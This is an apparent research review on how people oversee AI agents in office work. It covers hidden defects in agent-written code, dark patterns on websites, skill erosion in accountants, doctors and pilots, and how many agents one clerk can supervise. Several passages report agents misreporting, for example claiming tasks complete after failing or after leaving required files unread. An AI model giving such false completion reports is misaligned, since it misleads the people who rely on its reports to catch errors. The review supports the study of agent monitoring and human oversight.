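One task was to add up a club member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Someone who can't program could think of the refund test, as long as they know what a refund does.

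The researchers traced how far people got with the 71 silent defects.

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted test. Nearly everyone checked something, but about half never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Those who did produce such evidence usually understood it. An office that records whether its clerks "reviewed" each draft would count all 65 tasks as reviewed.

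Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in accounts, a clerk with ten years' experience of invoices should supervise better than a newcomer who uses agents every day, but nobody has tested this.

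Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated their checking as more thorough for the one they fixed. A supervisor deciding which approvals to review again should therefore ask clerks what they checked rather than how sure they are.

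A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the true drop may be much smaller. Comparing all silent defects before and after a visible failure showed no difference.

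Professional programmers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Tests are good evidence about whatever they cover, and relying on them is faster than reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. But an agent often writes the tests as well as the code, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026) points out that if the agent has misread the instructions, its tests will confirm the misreading.

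### When the agent reports that it has finished

Many people look first at the agent's final message, and some look at nothing else. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such messages are by running an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agent failed to fully complete 71 tasks. It claimed success on 64 of these, and on 61 of those 64 it mentioned no obstacle. On the other seven, it ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once. It never used the command for declaring failure.

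The agent fully solved 80.3% of the tasks overall, and 80.7% in the runs that ended with a claim of success. So someone who read only the final message would have learned almost nothing about whether the task had succeeded.

The researchers found no sign that the agent was strategically deceiving anyone. In several failed runs, it remarked in its reasoning that it was going in circles or that a method wasn't working, then declared the task done. Such remarks appeared in 83% of failures but also in 45% of successes. A clerk who searched the agent's reasoning for them would find many of the failures but would also flag many successful runs.

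False reports of success are common elsewhere, though the rate varies greatly with the agent and the task:

- On a set of tasks with personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that signal completion, with a range of 13% to 89% between models (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026)).
- In long programming projects, agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete without naming any problem, according to *Multi-step SWE*.
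- Agents with a set of files to review left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs gave a misleading report (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026)).
- Four of six text-based browser agents ended nearly every run by declaring it complete, though 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The researchers had deliberately altered the websites to cause trouble (*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026)).

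The unread files are the most worrying problem for an accounts department. If an agent reads 35 of 40 invoices and reports on "all invoices", the report looks normal, and the clerk would have to count the invoices to discover that five were missing.

People who read the whole trace catch more errors, but still miss some. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators examined 30 failed runs. The first answered "no mistake" for 11 of them and the second for 7. Of ten successful runs, the first flagged none and the second flagged one. Judges based on GPT-6 missed only 1 of 47 failed runs, but flagged 8 of the 10 successful ones, so an office that used them as a filter would still need someone to sort real errors from false alarms.

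Kumar and colleagues tried a different filter, an alarm based on the agent's behaviour while it works, not on its claims. Signs such as remarks about changing approach, unusual pauses and unexpected changes on the screen can trigger it. It detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. At those rates, about 30 failures and 19 successes would trigger it, so three alarms in five would be correct. The number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 when a stronger model replanned the task after an alarm.

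In hindsight, counting how much text the agent produced predicted failure almost as well as the alarm did. Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so a clerk with no special software could start with the drafts that took the agent unusually long. But the alarm was weak on failures that were quick and showed few signs of trouble, and a length count would miss those too, because an error such as misreading £4,500 as £5,400 need not add any steps.

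### Agreeing on a plan and stepping in later

If finished work is so hard to check, it may be better to prevent some errors. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided decisions between person and agent, and in how closely the person followed the work.

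Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's correction of such actions as much once the actions were visible. Participants' comments suggest that people needed not only the controls but also to realise, while the agent was working, when their judgement was needed.

Reducing the number of problems helps even if users get no better at fixing them. As a made-up example, suppose an agent does something problematic in 20 of 100 tasks and its user corrects the problem in 8, leaving 12 uncorrected. If planning halves the number of problems and the user still corrects 40% of them, 6 remain.

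People seem willing to engage with plans. Claude Code users, for example, rejected 39% of them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is an experiment on user involvement in planning and executing everyday tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise its result as showing that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust, which would mean accepting the agent's correct work and rejecting its errors. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because a user can improve a plan by adding a missing condition and still trust the agent too much when it carries out the plan.

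A plan can miss questions that come up during a task. Magentic-UI let its users edit the plan in advance, but in the aquarium task, the question of residency came up only when the agent reached a checkbox on the aquarium's website.

### Web pages that try to mislead

Websites can also use dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors towards a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In Tang, Chen and colleagues' *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern.

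Participants supervised a recording of Operator. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping the task. On average, people avoided the 16 tricks 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. The article reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its published rates are higher under supervision in only ten, 100% in both conditions in four, and lower under supervision in two.

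It is unclear how much of the improvement came from supervision, because Operator was good at avoiding tricks by itself. In the researchers' earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided eleven tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The next table averages the published rates for these two groups.

| | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven tricks that Operator avoided unaided | 90% | 98% |
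| Five tricks where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

In the eleven tasks where Operator didn't ask, a supervisor mostly only had to let the video run. The five where Operator asked depended more on the person's judgement, and people still fell for nearly half. These rates are rough because each condition had only about eleven people per task.

Many successes also came from participants giving up on the task. They often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a trick without recognising it. Stopping had no consequences for them in the experiment, but a clerk who abandons a supplier's website still has to place the order.

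Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and never saw the alternatives. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missing actions as they did so. The display showed what the agent was doing but gave participants little to judge it by. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest item.

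Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks when supervising Operator and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, and Operator skipping the manipulative parts of the page may explain some of it. Unlike the Magentic-UI participants, these 22 people were recruited through social media and word of mouth, though nearly all had a university degree. Operator dates from 2025, so newer agents may avoid more of the tricks.

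### Where a person's help raises the success rate

People can still be useful supervisors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, including Magentic-UI, in which an agent with human help did better than an agent alone. They also cite experiments with Collaborative Gym, a testing environment, in which collaboration improved results for both real and simulated users, although communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants removed 28 of the 71 silent defects, all of which would have remained without a reviewer.

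People often help agents with problems that are easy to see. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a web agent for 400 tasks, half of which they chose themselves. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, and took over when it could not manage a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA. Others intervened when they saw the agent's choice and realized they had forgotten to mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste.

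Helping an agent that is stuck on a menu raises the success rate, because the agent fails without help and may succeed with it. Giving this help requires no skill at spotting hidden errors, so people and agents together can have a high success rate even when the people catch few of the errors that look like success. An agent that stops at an unreadable scan is a nuisance for the clerk but fairly safe, because people are good at giving the help it needs.

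People also differ in how much they intervene. Huq and colleagues found four groups: those who alternated with the agent throughout, those who made brief corrections and handed control back, those who stepped in late and finished the job themselves, and those who rarely intervened. If an office gives all its staff the same controls, some may rarely use them.

### Features that measurably help and features that feel helpful

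User ratings are a weak guide to how well a feature works. Huq and colleagues trained a model to predict when a user would want to intervene, and had the agent ask at those moments. Users rated this agent 36.8% more useful. Sparing users needless interruptions would be a real benefit, but the higher rating isn't evidence that they caught more errors. A model trained on people's interventions also picks up their blind spots. If people never notice that the agent has assumed the wrong price, the data contain no intervention at that point, so the model learns not to predict one and the agent continues without asking.

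On average, people preferred the specification display, and it seems to have helped them find errors faster, but in the controlled study it made them more confident without making them more accurate. Its list of assumptions still looks worth keeping, because it shows choices that a record of actions leaves out. The display should show ticks only where something other than the agent's own account has confirmed them.

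Planning has better support, since an experiment with 48 people linked it to fewer problematic actions. Stopping for checks during a long task also has a measured benefit, in time rather than accuracy. If an agent takes ten three-minute steps and misreads its instructions in the second, a user who finds out at the end must have it repeat nine steps, which takes 27 minutes. Catching the mistake after the fifth step reduces this to four steps and 12 minutes. The software blogger Changkun describes an experiment in which a mathematical model chose when to check. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

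The strongest result comes from agents that checked their own work against the saved record. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had notes from earlier tasks on how to use a tool that had since changed. When agents followed the outdated notes and then opened the saved entry to see what they had done, 94 of 97 runs succeeded. Of the 184 runs in which they followed the notes but didn't look at the entry afterwards, 183 failed. The agents were not randomly assigned to look, so those that did may have been more careful in other ways too. But the gap is very large, and looking could explain it because an agent that sees its mistake in the saved entry still has time to correct it. Users would rarely have learned of a failure from the agent's final message, since 347 of 348 failed runs with outdated notes ended with the agent reporting the task as done.

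An approval screen could give the clerk the same kind of evidence. It would take the amount and the bank account directly from the payment system, not from the agent's summary, and show them beside the supplier's invoice and the purchase order. A payment of £5,400 against an invoice for £4,500 would then be easier to catch, provided the clerk looked at both figures. The screen would not reveal that the agent had picked the wrong purchase order if the amounts matched. None of these experiments tested such a screen with office staff.

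## An accounting firm that lost a skill to its software

The clerk has to know what a correct payment looks like, even with the invoice, the purchase order and the payment details side by side. That knowledge may fade once software does the work, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. The firm automated one difficult accounting task in 2008 and withdrew the software in 2015. Its accountants, some of them very experienced, then found they could no longer do the task properly.

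The software followed fixed rules, unlike an agent built on a language model, and the accountants remembered it as always correct. The case is therefore about the knowledge people need to notice errors, not about errors they missed while the software was running.

### Seven years of automatic depreciation

The task was fixed-asset accounting. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Its accounts and its tax return can use different yearly amounts, and someone has to track the difference. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. Each year, the company might write off €10,000 in its accounts and a quarter of the remaining value on its tax return.

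| Year | Written off in the accounts | Written off for tax | Total gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €14,063 | €27,813 |

If nobody records the gap, it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. AccComp kept the books of other companies, including energy firms with large and complicated assets. The tax rules changed often and came with little practical guidance, so accountants learned this work mainly by doing it.

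The new software, which the paper calls FAMSyst, needed only basic details such as the purchase price and the depreciation method. It calculated the amounts, matched the accounts with the tax figures, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Contact with the tax office, previously a routine part of the job, almost stopped.

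The researchers came across the skill erosion by chance in November 2016, while interviewing 13 AccComp employees about automation in general. Three accountants mentioned that they were struggling with work the old software used to do. The team followed this up until September 2020. In all, it held 25 interviews with 16 people: the 13 employees, two managers at the software's maker, and a director of the national association of accounting firms.

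Only four of the sixteen had experienced the erosion themselves, and nobody tested their skills before, during or after the years with FAMSyst. The evidence comes from people's memories, and some interviews took place about five years after the software was gone. Their accounts agreed, but colleagues who go through a crisis together may come to share an explanation of it.

### What the accountants stopped doing

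Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attention that the work requires, and all three declined.

Activity awareness means knowing what steps the task involves and what the software does at each one. FAMSyst could explain at the press of a key how it had handled an item, but the accountants rarely used this feature.

Competence maintenance means keeping up with the rules. The software's maker ran training courses, and AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend them and teach the others. Amy (all names are pseudonyms) recalled that she often didn't pay attention in the internal sessions because the software already had the new rules built in.

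Output assessment means checking the result. The accountants began sending reports to the tax office without examining them, though they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had a question, Mary pasted in the software's ready-made answer without thinking much about it.

AccComp had explanations, training and an appointed expert, which is much of what a careful office might arrange for its clerks today. Yet no one noticed the accountants' loss of skill until the software was gone. Most accountants could skip the external courses, and no one assessed what they knew. The explanations may have made the problem worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count them among the features that encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look up the reasons if they needed to. A clerk could be reassured in the same way by having an agent's trace available, even without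 reading it.

### How reliance feeds on itself

The paper describes the process as four connected loops. A balancing loop pulls a situation back towards where it started, while a reinforcing loop pushes it further away.

| Loop | Steps | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive work | The task is a burden → people work at it attentively → their skill grows → the task becomes less of a burden | Balancing |
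| Reliance | The task is a burden → people hand it to software → the burden falls at once | Balancing |
| Individual erosion | People rely on software → they become complacent → they pay less attention → their skill fades → the task becomes harder to do by hand → they rely on software more | Reinforcing |
| Organisational erosion | People rely on software → the firm performs better → managers become complacent → they stop enforcing training → people pay less attention, and skill fades as above | Reinforcing |

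The first two loops are competing ways to make a tedious task bearable. An accountant who works through depreciation cases attentively gets faster at them, but this takes a long time, whereas software brings relief immediately. At AccComp, each month without a problem gave the accountants another reason to stop paying attention. They forgot parts of the task and didn't learn the new rules, so the task became harder to do by hand, but they didn't notice because the software was doing it for them.

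Similarly, the managers had no business case for making everyone attend training, because the software freed staff for other work and nobody complained about the results. Knowledge of the task became concentrated in one person, the key user, and the team leader recalled that this didn't seem a major issue at the time.

The loops are a plausible reading of the interviews, but nobody has measured how strong each link is or how long it takes. The researchers showed the model to practising accountants, who found it relevant to their work. This suggests that the model describes something familiar, but not that it has the causes right. The accountants in the study ignored training and explanations that remained available throughout, which favours the model over plain forgetting. Complacency explains both this and why they could no longer do the calculations, while lack of practice would explain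 only the lost ability.

### A missing step that nobody noticed

In 2015 AccComp's managers wanted a single central accounting system, but the one they chose had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because FAMSyst had always done it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, adds that the accountants couldn't say what the new system should include when asked, because they didn't know everything the old one did. During the changeover, people had talked of leaving out a "luxury feature", which turned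 out to be the recording of these differences. One accountant recalled that it took a year to notice the omission.

A missing step is particularly hard to catch because it leaves no suspicious entry. The invoice clerk could face the same problem if the agent stopped claiming one supplier's early-payment discount. Each payment would match its invoice and purchase order, so only someone who remembered the discount would notice the omission.

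AccComp called in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct reports. Without them, one accountant said, the firm would have faced sanctions. The accountants then set about relearning the task:

- They opened old client records in FAMSyst, which they could still read, and worked backwards in spreadsheets to find out how it had reached its figures.
- They studied the software's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret them.
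- They solved example cases together in workshops and attended outside courses, which were now compulsory.
- They wrote their own manuals for later use.

By the middle of 2017, about two years after the changeover, their skills were clearly improving.

Because FAMSyst was reliable, the accountants' loss of skill stayed hidden and did no harm while the software ran. With an agent that makes occasional mistakes, some would reach the clerk every week, so the clerk's fading knowledge would start to do damage while the agent was still in use. But finding those mistakes would also give the clerk some practice, which the accountants never had. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

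### Lost, never learned, or temporarily worse

The earlier paper reports that two of the accountants struggled once the software was gone, but for different reasons. One had forgotten how to do the work manually, while the other had never done it before the software arrived, so they needed different help.

A third possibility is that people still have the skill but perform worse just after losing an aid, because their habits have adapted to it. On the day the software is off, this looks the same as the other two possibilities.

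| What has happened | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The person has lost the skill | They could once do the task unaided, and still can't after time to readjust | Relearning, then some regular practice |
| The person never acquired it | They have only ever done the task with the aid | Teaching from the beginning |
| The person is temporarily worse | They recover without any retraining | Advance warning and time to adjust |

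A single test without the aid can't distinguish between these. Researchers need to know how well people did before they had the aid, and to test them again some time after it is removed, but few studies do both.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics adopted it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

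Four Polish centres introduced such AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

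The study was observational. Every doctor got the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

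The paper attributes the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. If doctors did more of these examinations because they did fewer for screening, their total workload may have changed little, which weakens this objection. But the kind of patient may have changed in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't account for. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

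Another of the study's figures adds to this doubt. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped as much in Poland, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 21% of similar patients without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2), even if they had lost no skill. They actually found them in 22.4%. A change in patients could therefore account for the whole fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Alternatively, reliance on the AI may have made the doctors less careful even when it was on. The study cannot show which is right.

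Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen might half wait for one on days when none would appear. The researchers call the work hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about the study.

A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, without laboratory confirmation that these were adenomas.

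| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because some of those who found fewer polyps did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish study, which tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days, may have found a temporary effect.

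This result is reassuring but not conclusive. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill. The estimate for that group is also uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), still treats the Polish result as a preliminary signal that doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

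### What airline pilots kept and what faded

Pilots have used automation for much longer than three months. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. With everything switched off, they had to keep an up-to-date picture of the flight in their heads, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

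The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more informative than any estimate of how much the pilots had lost, because they all had experience with automation and nobody had tested them before they gained it. Keeping track of position without a map may be harder than steering, even for someone in good practice. But the pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse at the mental tasks. This fits the AccComp loop, in which people lose a skill both because they stop doing the work and because they stop following it.

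If office work is similar, a clerk who has worked with an agent for a year will still be able to read an invoice and type a payment. But the clerk may gradually lose track of which credit notes are open, which supplier is in dispute, and what has to happen before the books close.

### Learning a task with AI from the start

A clerk who joins after the agent starts without such a picture. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on people in this position. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, knew the programming language Python but not a particular library, a collection of ready-made code. They had to write a short program with the library, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

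Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used the AI. Those who let it write the code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. The groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the first group would have caught up later.

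*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who find puzzles difficult are probably more likely to ask, so the help may not explain all of the difference.

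Learning with AI does not always turn out badly. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors, in which those who had trained with AI later had better results. The sample is very small, and the study did not assign the doctors at random. But the AI in colonoscopy highlights something for the trainee to examine, whereas an assistant that writes a whole program can leave the learner with nothing to do.

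An employer may not be able to tell from a clerk's work whether the clerk has learned the skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't prevent them from using AI, but some also tried to qualify for competitions that ban it and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one has acquired the skill. The results are consistent with supervised competitions admitting people who practise alongside AI and excluding those who let it replace practice. An office could learn more about a new clerk from a few invoices done without the agent than from months of approved drafts.

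These studies tested doctors, pilots, programmers and puzzle solvers. None tested office staff on their own work before they had an agent and again after it was removed, so the size of the skill loss in an accounts department is unknown.

### Judging a result and producing it

An office may not mind if its clerk can no longer match invoices by hand, as long as the clerk can still spot the agent's mistakes. Whether people can still spot mistakes in work they can no longer do themselves depends on what they can compare the result with.

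A clerk can see that a payment of £5,400 doesn't match an invoice for £4,500 just by reading both. A depreciation figure has nothing similar to check it against, so the accountant has to recalculate it, or at least know roughly what it should be. A missing step is even harder to spot, because the reviewer has to know the whole procedure.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing facts and rules from knowing how to carry out a task. They think checking a result depends mainly on knowing facts and rules, so a person might retain enough of that knowledge through study without doing the work. But their informants found it hard to assess the software's reports without understanding how it had produced them. Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*, that writing a good prompt and evaluating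 the answer take different skills, but that both require competence in the field and long exposure to it.

The experiments suggest that the ability to do a task and the ability to check it overlap a good deal. In the study of silent defects in an agent's code, people who were better at writing code were also better at checking it. The pilots and the junior programmers were weakest at recognising failures and finding faults, which are a supervisor's tasks. An office therefore shouldn't assume that staff who stop doing the work will remain good at judging it. A direct test would compare how many planted errors people caught if they had only studied a task with how many they caught if they had also done it.

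### Skills that can lapse

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few drivers of automatic cars need to practise changing gear, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that maintaining obsolete skills takes time that people could spend learning more useful ones.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning for adenomas may spend more on inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this reallocation harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The accountants who worked with generative AI similarly shifted away from data entry.

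AccComp's decision to automate may still have been sound. To use invented figures, if the software saved four accountants five hours each per week, 46 weeks a year for seven years, it saved 6,440 hours in total. If each accountant then needed 500 hours to relearn the task, the net saving was still 4,440 hours, not counting what the firm paid the consultants. AccComp's accounting manager was glad that the team's knowledge had recovered, but still told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that profit margins were so thin that automation was "the way to go".

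This calculation leaves out the risk of sanctions and the damage to clients' trust. Much of the trouble also came from forgetting one small fact, that someone had to record the depreciation differences. The accountants could safely have forgotten how to calculate them by hand if they had kept a list of everything the software did, because they would then have known what to ask for when the new system arrived.

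How much time the office has to deal with a mistake also matters. AccComp could correct its reports months later with outside help. But if an agent is about to pay a fraudster, the clerk needs to recognise the danger before the payment goes out, so the office has to keep the knowledge needed to do that.

A skill may look obsolete only because nothing has changed yet. Esko Penttinen, another of the AccComp researchers, tells Athow that companies should work through scenarios such as a tool suddenly becoming unavailable or a rule changing. At AccComp, the change was a management decision to tidy up its software, which is easier to foresee than a technical failure.

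### Practising without the software

The usual advice for skills that should not lapse is to practise them without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend having doctors work for periods with the AI off, and recording separately how well they perform with and without it. Ruissalo suggests training employees in environments without automation, holding workshops on unusual cases, and regularly asking employees to justify a result.

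The advice is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. That much practice did not prevent a decline in their skill, if one really occurred. If none did, the study doesn't show whether the practice helped. The pilots kept their manual control skills with little practice, and their mental skills seemed to depend more on whether they followed the flight while the automation was on.

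This suggests that practice should make people think through the task, not merely do it by hand. AccComp's accountants recovered by working out why the old software had produced each figure. An office could do something similar by having the clerk process a few invoices from start to finish before seeing the agent's version. By comparing the two, the clerk would learn what the agent had assumed, and the office would learn whether the clerk could still do the work. The exercise would work best with unusual cases, such as credit notes and disputed deliveries, because those are the ones people forget.

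Armed forces have long faced the same problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real. The review considers the resources this requires as well as the method, and an office must do the same. Ten practice invoices at five minutes each would take 50 minutes of a morning in which the clerk already has 300 drafts to review.

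## How many agents one person can supervise

Those 300 drafts come from a single agent. Adding a second agent to chase late payers or reconcile bank statements costs the firm little, and one clerk may soon be responsible for five. Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can run since the early 2000s, and their formulas apply fairly easily to software agents.

### Neglect time and interaction time

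*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, starts with a simple robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. While it travels, the user can do something else. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT), which they call interaction effort, is how long the user then needs to get it going properly again.

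One robot therefore takes up IT ÷ (NT + IT) of the user's time. If that share is a fifth, the user can run five robots. The number of robots is called the fan-out (FO), and it is the share turned upside down:

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an office agent works for 20 minutes and then needs a 5-minute review. The fan-out, or the number of agents one clerk can supervise, is 20/5 + 1, or 5. The clerk reviews the first agent's work from 9.00 to 9.05 and then reviews the other four in turn. The fifth review ends at 9.25, just as the first agent finishes its next 20 minutes of work, so the clerk has no free time.

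Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a variant that divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. For the same office agent this gives 20/5, or 4, if the agent stops working during the review. The clerk has five agents in rotation, but only four are working at any moment, while the fifth waits for the clerk to finish reading. The variant counts only the working agents, so Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

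Both formulas assume that the person turns to each machine at the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, added waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell also describe a reorientation delay, in which the operator has to recall what the drone was doing, but they count it as part of interaction time. Waiting time and interaction time are both in the denominator, so if waiting or reorientation adds 5 minutes to each of the clerk's reviews, the fan-out drops to 20/(5 + 5) + 1, or 3.

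Whether a clerk can supervise more than three agents depends on the kind of delay. Reorientation takes the clerk's own time, so if that causes the delay, three is a firm limit. If agents are instead queueing for the clerk's attention, only their time is lost, because the clerk is busy with another agent's work. Draft payments can wait, so an office that doesn't mind idle agents could then give the clerk more than three.

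The 20 minutes is also only an example. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds without human intervention in January 2026. At the 99.9th percentile, these stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Newer agents probably work alone for longer. But if an agent works for 45 seconds and then needs an answer that takes a minute, the fan-out is 1.75, so a clerk supervising even two agents would sometimes keep one waiting.

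### What happened as the number of robots rose

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out with simulated robots searching a maze. Each person was given 18 robots and had to find ten targets. Earlier participants had often collected their pay without trying hard, so the researchers had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes. The table gives the average number of robots that people kept moving.

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
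|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
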